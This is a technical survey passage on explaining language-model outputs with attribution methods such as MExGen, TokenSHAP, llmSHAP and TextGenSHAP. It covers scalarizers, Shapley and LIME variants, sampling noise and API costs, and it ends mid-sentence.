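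Suppose a model always picks the most likely token and gives a 20-token answer that begins with "Yes". Removing one sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises that of "No" to 0.6. Given "Yes", the other 19 tokens are as likely as before, so the average log-probability of the original answer falls by only 0.02, but the model now answers "No". Removing a different sentence instead lowers the probability of a date in the answer from 0.9 to 0.6. The average log-probability again falls by 0.02, but the model still gives the same answer. Scoring the original answer's log-probability therefore gives the two sentences the same score, while comparing newly generated answers with the original makes the first sentence look decisive and the second irrelevant.

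### MExGen's scalarizers

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MExGen and the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns generated text into one number. The first version of the paper covered only encoder-decoder models. The version published at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, added three decoder-only models (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

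If the model's token probabilities are available, MExGen can use its Log Prob scalarizer, which divides Captum's sum by the number of tokens in the original answer. This makes scores for long and short answers easier to compare but doesn't change the ranking of input parts for any one answer.

The other scalarizers need only text:

| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sim | cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new answers |
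| BERT | how closely the tokens of the two answers match in meaning (BERTScore) |
| BART | how probable a second model finds the old answer after reading the new one |
| SUMM | the same idea with log-odds, modelled on the SHAP library's approach to text-only models |
| Log NLI | log-odds that one answer entails the other |

Sim may miss a factual change that Log NLI would catch, because embeddings of "closed until May" and "closed until June" are probably very similar. If Log NLI checks only whether the old answer entails the new one, it would miss the loss of the date when "The bridge is closed until May" becomes "The bridge is closed", since the first entails the second. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore combined both directions of entailment in their experiments.

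### Dividing the text and refining the important parts

MExGen first divides the input into sentences, which it can later split into words or phrases. To find phrases, it uses the sentence's grammatical tree, in which every word depends on another. If a branch is within the length limit, which was ten words in the experiments, it becomes a phrase. Otherwise, the algorithm splits it. A second pass rejoins some fragments, such as a preposition and its object.

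Users can exclude parts of the prompt from attribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues excluded punctuation, system prompts and the question in their question-answering tests, so the attributions show which parts of the passage mattered for a given question, but not how the question's wording affected the answer.

The refinement step then splits the important sentences into phrases. It rescales the sentence scores so the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1, and splits a sentence only if its score is among the k highest and reaches a threshold. Finally, MExGen computes new scores for the resulting mixture of phrases and whole sentences.

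This saves many model calls, but it can miss repeated information. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged. Both then get low scores, and MExGen may not refine either.

### C-LIME and L-SHAP

MExGen can use three attribution methods. Leave-one-out removes each part separately and records how far the score falls. The other two are versions of LIME and SHAP that also remove parts in combination.

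Like LIME, C-LIME fits a weighted linear function, but it uses far fewer altered copies of the input, about five or ten per part. LIME's default is thousands of copies regardless of the input's length. C-LIME removes at most two or three parts from each copy. It groups the copies by how many parts were removed and gives each group the same total weight. Unlike standard LIME, which selects a few parts, it keeps a coefficient for every part.

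L-SHAP restricts the Shapley calculation to a part's neighbours. Let S be the scalarizer's score, let N_s contain the parts within M positions of part s, and let x^(A) be the input without the parts in A. The attribution is

$$\xi_s=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{A\subseteq N_s,\ |A|\le K}\binom{|N_s|}{|A|}^{-1}\bigl(S(x^{(A)})-S(x^{(A\cup\{s\})})\bigr)$$

For each number of missing neighbours from 0 to K, the formula takes the average effect of also removing s. It then averages these K + 1 averages. For larger models, the paper uses M = 1 and K = 2. With this setting, the first and last parts have only one neighbour, so the case with two missing neighbours doesn't exist, but the formula still divides by three. If the software follows the formula exactly, those two parts get only two thirds of the score they should have.

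The number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of parts d. The L-SHAP counts below follow from the formula, assuming that the program never runs the same altered input twice:

| Method | Calls for d parts | d = 10 | d = 14 | d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | 11 | 15 | 201 |
| L-SHAP, M = 1, K = 2 | 4d − 4 | 36 | 52 | 796 |
| L-SHAP, M = 2, K = 2 | 9d − 21 | 69 | 105 | 1,779 |
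| C-LIME, ten copies per part | 10d | 100 | 140 | 2,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | 1,024 | 16,384 | about 1.6 × 10^60 |

Even leave-one-out needs many model calls for long documents. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) studies how many calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, under a stability assumption.

### A ten-sentence document

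Suppose a model summarises a ten-sentence news article as "The council will close the Mill Bridge until May because of cracks." All the scores in this example are invented. With the full article, the average log-probability of the summary's tokens is −0.40. Leave-one-out gives the following drops:

| Sentence removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
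| Drop in score | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Removing sentence 3 lowers the score to −1.30, which means the typical probability of a summary token falls from 0.67 to 0.27. The negative score for sentence 7 means the summary is slightly more likely without that sentence.

For the smallest summarisation model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues refined up to three sentences whose rescaled scores passed a threshold of 1/3. Here, sentence 3 scores 1 after rescaling and sentence 5 scores −0.30, so only sentence 3 would be refined. For larger models, they refined the top quarter of sentences without a threshold, which would also include sentence 5.

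Sentence 3 reads "Engineers found cracks in the Mill Bridge on Monday, so the council will close it until May." Splitting it into five phrases produces 14 parts, the phrases plus the other nine sentences. Leave-one-out needs only five more calls because the sentence scores haven't changed:

| Phrase removed | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Engineers found cracks | 0.40 |
| in the Mill Bridge | 0.10 |
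| on Monday | 0.01 |
| so the council will close it | 0.25 |
| until May | 0.05 |

The drops for the individual phrases add up to 0.81, while the drop for the whole sentence is 0.90, because leave-one-out scores aren't additive. The score for "until May" looks too low for a date that appears in the summary because sentence 4 reads "Buses will take another route until May", so the model can still get the date from there.

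L-SHAP detects this because sentence 4 is next to "until May". Removing the phrase lowers the score by 0.05 when sentence 4 is present, whether or not the preceding phrase is. Suppose the drop is 0.60 when sentence 4 is missing, again regardless of the preceding phrase. The averages for zero, one and two missing neighbours are then 0.05, 0.325 and 0.60, and their mean is 0.325. "Until May" becomes one of the more important phrases, but this takes 42 further calls instead of five. If the date were repeated in sentence 9 instead, L-SHAP would miss the repetition. C-LIME can remove any two parts together, but this pair would be one of 91, so it would have little influence on the fitted coefficients.

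### Faithfulness against PartitionSHAP and Captum

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two collections of news articles, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The main comparison covered three encoder-decoder models (DistilBART, Flan-T5-Large and Flan-UL2) and one decoder-only model, Llama 3 8B. Each experiment used 500 or 1,000 examples.

For the faithfulness test, they removed the highest-ranked parts until at least 20 percent of the tokens were gone, and measured how far the scalarizer's score fell. They ranked parts by attribution per token, so that long sentences had no automatic advantage. A larger area under the resulting curve is better. The baseline was the SHAP library's partition algorithm, which the paper calls PartitionSHAP, with its attributions summed over all output tokens. It could use at least as many model calls as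 MExGen. These are the areas for Llama 3 8B, which the researchers could access only as text, with SUMM as the scalarizer:

| Dataset | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen lost on only one of the eight combinations of model and dataset. On Flan-UL2 with CNN/Daily Mail, PartitionSHAP scored 33.2 and the best version of MExGen scored 32.1.

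On Llama, plain leave-one-out achieved nearly all of the advantage. This suggests that dividing the text into sentences, phrases and words mattered more than choosing between LIME and SHAP. MExGen may also have benefited from deleting text, as the test does, while PartitionSHAP ran with the SHAP library's default settings, which replace hidden tokens.

The comparison with Captum isolates the change to LIME better, because both methods used the same parts and the same number of calls. C-LIME clearly beat Captum's LIME, but the two were compared only on DistilBART with XSUM. The test needed token probabilities, which the researchers didn't have for Llama, and Captum didn't support Flan-T5. It is still unknown whether C-LIME would also beat Captum's LIME on decoder-only models.

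### Models' own explanations

Asking the model which parts of an article it used takes only one extra call. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the parts of each article, showed the model its own summary and asked it to list the most important parts in order. They tried this with Granite 3.3 8B from IBM and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, using the same faithfulness measure:

| Dataset | Model | Scalarizer | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
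|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite 3.3 | Log Prob | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite 3.3 | BART | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BART | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite 3.3 | Log Prob | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite 3.3 | BART | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BART | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

C-LIME won every time, but its lead over DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail is small, and leave-one-out only tied there. The size of the lead depends heavily on the scalarizer. Granite's own ranking looks poor when the test measures the probability of the old summary, and much better when it compares new summaries. The test probably also disadvantages the models, because their lists contain no scores to divide by length, so a long sentence at the top can use up much of the 20 percent. DeepSeek-V3 dates from late 2024, so newer models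 may do better.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers gave the model several documents and asked it which one's removal would change its decision most. It named the right document on only 26 percent of 200 questions.

An explanation can also be useful without being a faithful ranking. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and another model's answer. GPT-5-mini then had to predict that model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to its accuracy:

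| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen's top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| MExGen's top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The results support MExGen's use of sentences, since single words barely helped. Sentence attributions also helped more than explanations that the models wrote afterwards. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit had little to do with the particular model that produced it. Llama's reasoning still added 18.2 points on average when GPT-5-mini used it to predict the other two models' answers. It probably contained information about the passage that would help predict any competent reader's answer.

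### The user study

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Participants saw news articles with coloured highlights and judged which of two explanations better showed how DistilBART had produced its summary. They chose the BERT scalarizer over Log Prob by 57 to 35 percent, and C-LIME significantly more often than L-SHAP. They showed no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, even though C-LIME had a clear advantage in the automated tests.

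*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation seems to people, and from utility, which is how much it helps them achieve a goal. The survey measured plausibility, as did the comparisons with human annotators, so the preference for BERT is not evidence that BERT describes the model better.

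### When scalarizers disagree

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used C-LIME on DistilBART's summaries to compare the rankings that different scalarizers produce. The rank correlation was 0.95 between BART and SUMM and 0.91 between BERT and Sim. Log Prob correlated less with the text-only scalarizers, at 0.58 for BERT and Sim and 0.43 for BART. On Flan-T5's answers to SQuAD questions, the correlations between Log Prob and the others were only 0.37 to 0.39. DistilBART and Flan-T5 are both encoder-decoder models, so the correlations could differ for decoder-only models.

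Lower agreement is expected because Log Prob rescores the original answer, while the other scalarizers compare it with new ones. If a sentence ranks high with Log Prob but low with the others, it probably makes the original wording more likely without determining what the model says. A sentence with the opposite pattern may control an early choice, like the "Yes" in the example above, that changes the rest of the answer. Reading a few of the new answers will usually show which explanation applies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend Log Prob when probabilities are available, because its rankings did well whichever scalarizer they used for testing. This makes sense for explaining a particular text, but looking at new answers is better for finding out what would change the model's conclusion.

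Even a small change in how the score is defined can change the explanation. Nguyen attributed the same output tokens using three closely related scores: the raw score, the probability and its logarithm. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. The experiment used integrated gradients, so these numbers may not carry over to SHAP or LIME.

The choice of score can also reverse a comparison between explanation methods. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They measured how well a target sentence was preserved when the model saw only the facts an explanation had selected, then subtracted the score for the model without those facts. With entailment as the score, Gemma 2 9B's own explanations beat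 a text-only version of LIME by 0.289 to 0.250. With cosine similarity, LIME won by 0.298 to −0.065. LIME also did better on log-likelihood, but those figures are hard to trust because LIME scored exactly 0.421 for both Gemma and Llama, and a simple text-matching baseline scored exactly 0.725 for both.

Even when all the scalarizers give a part a low score, it can still support the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a programming manual whose content the model learned in training. Removing the relevant passage has little effect, so the passage looks irrelevant. The researchers used four methods related to MExGen to compare attributions before and after fine-tuning models on some of the source material. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.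 Fine-tuning can change a model in other ways, so existing knowledge may not explain the entire difference.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unsuitable for language models, which may ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training. It adds that unnatural inputs can cause other behaviour, such as refusals. Refusals are a serious problem for text-only scalarizers, because a refusal differs from almost any answer and so makes the removed part look important. Reliance on existing knowledge is a less serious problem. If the answer stays the same without a passage, the model didn't need that passage, but the passage may still support the answer, so it would be a mistake to discard it as evidence.

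## Random answers and text-only access: TokenSHAP and llmSHAP

Many commercial models return text without token probabilities, so the only way to apply SHAP or LIME to them is to compare newly generated answers. An encoder classifier gives the same text the same score every time, but a chatbot usually draws its tokens at random and can answer the same prompt differently on each run. If removing a word changes the answer, the cause may be the missing word or chance. TokenSHAP (2024) applies Shapley values to such answers without correcting for this randomness, and llmSHAP (2025) works out how the randomness affects the Shapley properties.

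### What the interfaces return

With full access to a model, teacher forcing gives the probability of the original answer after every altered prompt. OpenAI's interface doesn't offer this, even when it returns probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, users can get the log-probability of each token the model writes and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. These are all for the model's new answer to the altered prompt. Once that answer differs from the original, the probabilities that follow depend on different earlier words, so they can't be used to score the original answer.

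The list is enough for a classification prompt with a one-token label, as long as the label stays among the top 20. If the label drops off the list, the user knows only that its probability is at most 1/21, because 20 other tokens are at least as likely, so its log-odds are −3.0 or lower. In the GPT-2 example, the log-odds of "vodka" ranged from −6.9 to −11.3, so a list of 20 tokens could have missed the word after every prompt.

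Many current models don't return even this much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for log-probabilities and temperature unless they switch the model's reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI has since added GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which have their own migration guide, so the rules for those models may differ.

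Documented settings don't always work either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. The error later disappeared for GPT-5.4, but a user still got it on the mini version.

Probabilities from a reasoning model would also be harder to use. The model writes its reasoning first, and the probability of each answer token depends on that reasoning. In another run, the model might reason differently and give the same answer a much lower probability.

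Claude models seem to offer less. LiteLLM, a program that translates OpenAI-style requests for other companies' models, doesn't list log-probabilities among the settings it supports for Anthropic. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting. Companies that host open-weight models can offer more. For example, LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has a setting for how many top-token log-probabilities to request from Fireworks, one such host.

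In principle, a user can estimate a missing token probability by sampling. Some interfaces let the user write the start of the model's answer, which Anthropic calls prefill. The user could supply the original answer up to just before a given token, run the model 100 times and count how often it generates that token next. For a probability near 0.5, the standard error would be 0.05. But scoring a 200-token answer this way takes 20,000 calls for each altered prompt, and Claude models that don't support prefill return an error when a request includes it.

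### TokenSHAP

TokenSHAP needs only text because its value function is the similarity between the new answer and the original one. As Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) describe it in *TokenSHAP*, the method works as follows:

1. Run the full prompt and keep the answer as the reference.
2. For each token in the prompt, make a copy that lacks only that token. The "tokens" can also be words or longer pieces of text.
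3. Add random subsets of the tokens until the number of copies reaches a chosen share of all possible subsets. This is the Monte Carlo sampling in the method's description.
4. Have the model write a new answer to every copy.
5. Calculate the similarity of each new answer to the reference.
6. For each token, take the average similarity of the copies that contain it and subtract the average of the copies that don't.
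7. Rescale the results so that different prompts are comparable.

The subtraction in step 6 is simpler than the Shapley formula. An earlier version of the paper by Horovicz and Goldshmidt describes an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value, which averages the change from adding a token to subsets of random size. But the pseudocode in that version already uses the subtraction, and the published version describes only the subtraction. If every subset were included, the subtraction would give roughly a Banzhaf value, as in TabSHAP.

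With fewer subsets, step 2 introduces a bias. For a ten-token prompt, a share of 10 percent gives 102 copies: ten that lack one token and 92 random ones. A token that has no effect is present in nine of the ten nearly complete copies and absent from one. Suppose removing any other single token gives a similarity of 0.9, removing the irrelevant token gives 1.0, and the random subsets average 0.5 with or without it. The average is then 0.57 for copies with the token and 0.51 for copies without it, so the irrelevant token gets a score of about 0.05 before rescaling. The bias raises every token's score by a similar amount, so the ranking should stay the same, but a positive score doesn't show that a token mattered.

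The published pseudocode also probably contains an error. It sets the number of copies to the smaller of the token count and the chosen share of subsets, when it should use the larger. As written, it never draws a random subset, so it ranks tokens in the same order as leave-one-out.

### TokenSHAP's tests

The main experiment inserted random words at random places in prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models. A good method should give the inserted words less importance than the original ones. The table shows the average importance of original words minus that of inserted words:

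| Method | Difference |
|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 |
| Llama 3, asked to rate the words itself | 0.019 |
| Random scores | 0.017 |

Horovicz and Goldshmidt conclude that TokenSHAP "significantly excelled". But random scores should give a difference near zero, so their 0.017 suggests that chance alone can produce gaps about half as large as TokenSHAP's. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts or confidence intervals. It also doesn't compare TokenSHAP with leave-one-out, which would show whether the random subsets help. The test also assumes that the inserted words don't affect the answer. If one does, a faithful method should give it a high score.

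A second experiment compared the estimates with the values computed from all subsets. When the sample included the leave-one-out copies, which each lack a single token, the estimates stayed fairly close to the full values even with few or no random subsets. Without those copies, small samples were noisy, and accuracy improved only once the sample covered about 40 percent of all subsets. Sampling that many is practical only for very short prompts, because it takes 409 answers for ten tokens and about 419,000 for 20. On a normal prompt, TokenSHAP therefore has to rely mostly on leave-one-out copies.

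Horovicz and Goldshmidt list the amount of computation and the variation between runs as limitations of TokenSHAP. They attribute the variation to the random choice of subsets. The model's random answers also cause variation, and would do so even if TokenSHAP used every subset.

### Similar words, opposite meanings

TokenSHAP measures similarity with TF-IDF, which represents each answer as a list of word counts and gives rarer words more weight. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists: 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Suppose the original answer is "The drug is safe to take with alcohol", and removing different words from the prompt produces these two answers:

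| New answer | Shared words | Similarity, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe to take with alcohol | 8 | 0.94 |
| You can drink while on this medicine | 0 | 0 |

For the first answer, the calculation is 8/√(8 × 9), or about 0.94. Giving "not" extra weight would lower the result only slightly. The prompt word whose removal reversed the advice therefore looks almost irrelevant, while the word whose removal changed only the phrasing looks decisive.

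Embedding similarity would capture the paraphrase but could still miss the reversal, as MExGen's Sim scalarizer can, so an entailment model is safer here. Horovicz and Goldshmidt suggest better measures of meaning as future work.

### Why random answers break additivity

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) starts from the fact that Shapley's theory assumes a fixed score for every subset. When answers are random, the value function is random too, because each subset has a distribution of scores and every run draws a new score from it.

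Two features are enough to show the consequence. Let the score be 0.20 with neither feature and 1.00 with both, and assume for simplicity that these two scores are always the same. The score with only a is 0.70 on one run and 0.60 on another, and the score with only b is 0.50 and then 0.54. A program that runs the model afresh for each attribution could calculate:

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12(0.70-0.20)+\tfrac12(1.00-0.50)=0.50$$

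$$\phi_b=\tfrac12(0.54-0.20)+\tfrac12(1.00-0.60)=0.37$$

The attributions add up to 0.87, although the features together raised the score by only 0.80. Normally, the score for feature a alone appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels out. Here the two draws differ, so 0.07 is left over.

Caching fixes this. The program runs each subset once, stores the score and reuses it for every feature. Naudot and colleagues compare this with three other variants. In the standard one, each score is a fresh draw. The sliding-window variant calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time while keeping all the others in the prompt, then averages over the windows. The last is leave-one-out, which they call counterfactual. The table shows the number of model calls for n features, with w as the window size, and whether each variant keeps three Shapley properties:

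| Variant | Calls | n = 10, w = 3 | Attributions add up | Equal credit for interchangeable features | Zero for a feature that changes no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | n · 2ⁿ | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| Cached | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | 2ʷ(n − w + 1) | 64 | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The proof for the sliding window uses an example with four features, but its arithmetic leaves out the features outside the window, which the stated algorithm includes. The algorithm gives attributions of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 instead of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The conclusion still holds, because the attributions sum to 3.25 instead of the correct 2 and two interchangeable features get different values.

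Naudot and colleagues point out that the guarantees in the last two columns apply only if the measured scores are equal. When answers are random, the scores with and without a word will almost always differ slightly, even if the word has no influence on the model, so its attribution won't be exactly zero. Caching doesn't help, because the prompts with and without the word are different subsets and their answers are sampled separately. The cached variant satisfies all the Shapley properties only for one stored table of scores, and another run would produce a different table.

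In both the standard and cached variants, random answers make the attributions noisy but don't bias them. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts scores, so the average attribution over many runs is the exact Shapley value of the average score.

Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is in use. They also discuss averaging several answers per subset, which reduces the noise but doesn't make the attributions add up if each calculation uses fresh answers. If the program caches the average for each subset, the attributions add up exactly and are less noisy.

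### llmSHAP's experiment

Naudot and colleagues tested the variants on GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, and each symptom was a feature. The score was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new and original answers. The researchers then compared each variant's attributions with those of the standard variant, again by cosine similarity.

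The cached variant matched the standard one most consistently as the number of symptoms grew from four to ten. Leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and a sliding window of three symptoms fell in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the standard and cached variants, and roughly linearly for the other two. Naudot and colleagues note that small windows weren't proportionally worse, so the time saved may be worthwhile. They plot the results but give no summary numbers.

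The standard variant is a questionable reference because its own values are noisy, being computed from random answers. The cached variant estimates the same quantity from the same subsets, so its close match was predictable. The experiment shows how well the variants that need less computation approximate Shapley values, but it doesn't test whether any variant identifies the symptoms that influenced the model, which would have required a deletion test.

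### How many answers are enough

Suppose the similarity score of a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of m answers then has a standard deviation of 0.1/√m, and the difference between two such averages has

$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

| Answers to each prompt (m) | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0.010 |

If removing all 20 words of a prompt lowers the similarity by 0.6, the average word accounts for 0.03. With one answer per prompt, noise of 0.141 would hide an effect that small. Reducing the noise to 0.01 takes 200 answers with the word and 200 without it, or 4,200 for leave-one-out on the whole prompt. OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 answers per request, but the company charges for every token the model generates.

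Shapley values need fewer answers per prompt than leave-one-out because each attribution averages over many subsets. With ten features and independent noise of 0.1 in every score, a cached Shapley value has a standard deviation of about 0.022 with one answer per subset and just under 0.01 with five. Five answers per subset make 5,120 in total, compared with 2,200 for leave-one-out at the same precision. The full Shapley calculation therefore needs a little over twice as many answers as leave-one-out, a far smaller gap than that between the 1,024 and 11 calls in the table above.

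However, TokenSHAP and llmSHAP compare the other answers with one original answer, the reference, which is also random, and generating more answers can't correct for an unlucky reference. Suppose a model answers "flu" 70 percent of the time and "cold" 30 percent, and removing "fever" from the prompt changes this to 40 and 60 percent. If a matching answer scores 1 and any other scores 0, the leave-one-out attribution of "fever" is +0.3 when the reference is "flu" and −0.3 when it is "cold". Both are correct for their reference, but a user who sees only one could easily misjudge how "fever" affects the answer. It therefore makes sense to generate several original answers first and check whether they agree.

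### Does temperature zero help?

At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most likely token at every step, so in theory each prompt has one answer and the value function is no longer random. Naudot and colleagues also ran their comparison this way, with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random generator). They rightly put "deterministic" in quotation marks, because answers can still vary. OpenAI never guaranteed that a fixed seed would give identical results, and it has deprecated the setting. Servers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The rest of the answer may then differ.

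Setting the temperature to zero isn't possible with GPT-6 Astra or Claude 5 Sonnet, because users can't control their temperature. Where it is possible, it changes what the attributions explain. In the flu example, a removal that lowers the probability of "flu" from 70 to 55 percent has no effect at temperature zero, while one that lowers it to 45 percent changes the answer every time. If the deployed system runs at a higher temperature, its users see a gradual shift instead. Temperature zero therefore suits systems that already use it. For others, repeated sampling describes the system's behavior more accurately, though it requires more model calls.

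### Comparing sets of answers

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, avoid the single reference by comparing two sets of answers. Their method replaces a word with a close neighbour, such as a synonym from GPT-4, instead of deleting it. Their sample code draws 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to the altered one, and the experiments use a temperature of 1. The method then compares the answers' embeddings by calculating the energy distance between the two sets:

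$$E=2A-B-C$$

A is the average distance between an original answer and a new one, B is the average distance among the original answers, and C is the average among the new ones. If the two sets come from the same distribution, E is close to zero no matter how much the answers vary.

In the flu example, let the distance be 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, and suppose replacing "fever" has the same effect as removing it did. Then A is 0.54, B is 0.42 and C is 0.48, so E is 0.18. E is never negative, so no single answer can reverse its sign, but E also doesn't show whether the word made "flu" more or less likely. The method changes one word at a time, so it doesn't average over subsets as Shapley values do.

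A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the difference. The program splits the 80 answers at random into two groups of 40 and recalculates E, repeating this 500 times by default. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an E at least as large as the original one. The test needs no further model calls.

As with LIME-LLM's rewriting, the meaning of a score depends on the replacement. If "breathlessness" replaces "dyspnea" in a medical note, a low score is desirable and doesn't mean that the symptom was unimportant. A high score means either that the model is oversensitive to wording or that the replacement changed the facts. Rauba and colleagues, however, take high scores for words such as "agreement" and "California" in their legal example as reassurance that the model focuses on the right terms. If another state replaced "California", the high score does show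 that the model uses the location, but if the replacement was only another way of writing "California", the score shows an oversensitivity to wording that should concern a lawyer.

In their medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a p-value below 0.05, and they conclude that the model is stable. But with 40 answers per prompt, the test could have missed a small effect. They also compared word rankings across seven models, and the highest rank correlation between any two was 0.44. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which they give as an example of relatively similar models, had a correlation of only 0.14. Some of this disagreement may be noise, and repeating the analysis on the same model would have shown how much.

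*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the approach to any change of prompt, using a different distance measure. The researchers placed instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question and expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, while "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" did. For Gemma 2 9B, three medical roles had a significant effect and the other roles did not.

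That paper also addresses the problem of testing many changes at once. If a prompt has 60 different words and none of them matters, about three will still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The standard correction, called Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0008. With 500 random splits, the smallest p-value the paper's formula can produce is about 0.002, so no word could meet that threshold. Around 1,200 splits would be enough and would take little computation, but detecting small effects at such a strict threshold also takes more answers from the model. The p-values and effect sizes also depend on the embedding model, as Rauba and colleagues found. Users can check this with little extra computation by analysing the same answers with a second embedding model.

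## Reducing the cost: TextGenSHAP and smaller substitute models

Generating several answers to every altered prompt multiplies an already large workload. TextGenSHAP (2024) speeds up each explanation while keeping the original model. A method published at ACL in 2026 runs most of the calculation on a smaller model, which raises the question of whether an explanation of one model also applies to another.

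### Where the cost comes from

Exact Shapley values for a 200-word prompt would take 2²⁰⁰ model runs, so explainers often sample random orderings of the words instead. For each ordering, they start with an empty prompt and add the words one at a time, running the model after each addition. Ten orderings take about 2,000 runs and still give noisy values. If the same prompt has ten sentences, exact values for the sentences take only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs.

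Trying several replacements for the hidden parts multiplies the number of runs again. AlMarri and colleagues used five rows of replacement values, so they needed five times as many runs.

Each run also has two costs. As *DARIC* (2026) describes, a language model first processes the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose an explainer tests 200 parts of a prompt in ten orders and deletes the hidden ones, so the average run contains half the prompt. Each run produces a new 200-token answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, list GPT-4o at $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, one explanation costs:

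| Prompt length | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 0.3 million | 0.4 million | $4.75 |
| 10,000 tokens | 10 million | 0.4 million | $29.00 |

Most of the cost comes from generating answers for the short prompt and from processing the input for the long one. Teacher forcing, where a model supports it, removes the need to generate answers, but the model still has to process every altered prompt.

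### How TextGenSHAP scores an answer

Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2024), in *TextGenSHAP*, wanted to explain short answers to questions that a model answers from several retrieved passages. Their method doesn't use a fixed target text or a similarity score. It counts how often each part of the input changes the answer:

1. Hide all the passages by replacing their tokens with padding.
2. Reveal the passages one at a time in a random order. After each one, have the model write an answer, always choosing the most likely token.
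3. Whenever the answer changes, credit the new answer to the passage just revealed.
4. Repeat with other random orders and divide the counts by the number of orders.

In one example, the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. A passage listing the winners gets 100 percent for "Wilhelm Conrad Rontgen", the correct answer. A passage about Norwegian Americans gets 28 percent for "Ernest Lawrence", who won in 1939. The explanation also shows what the model tends to output when the best passage is missing.

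The score of part i for answer y is

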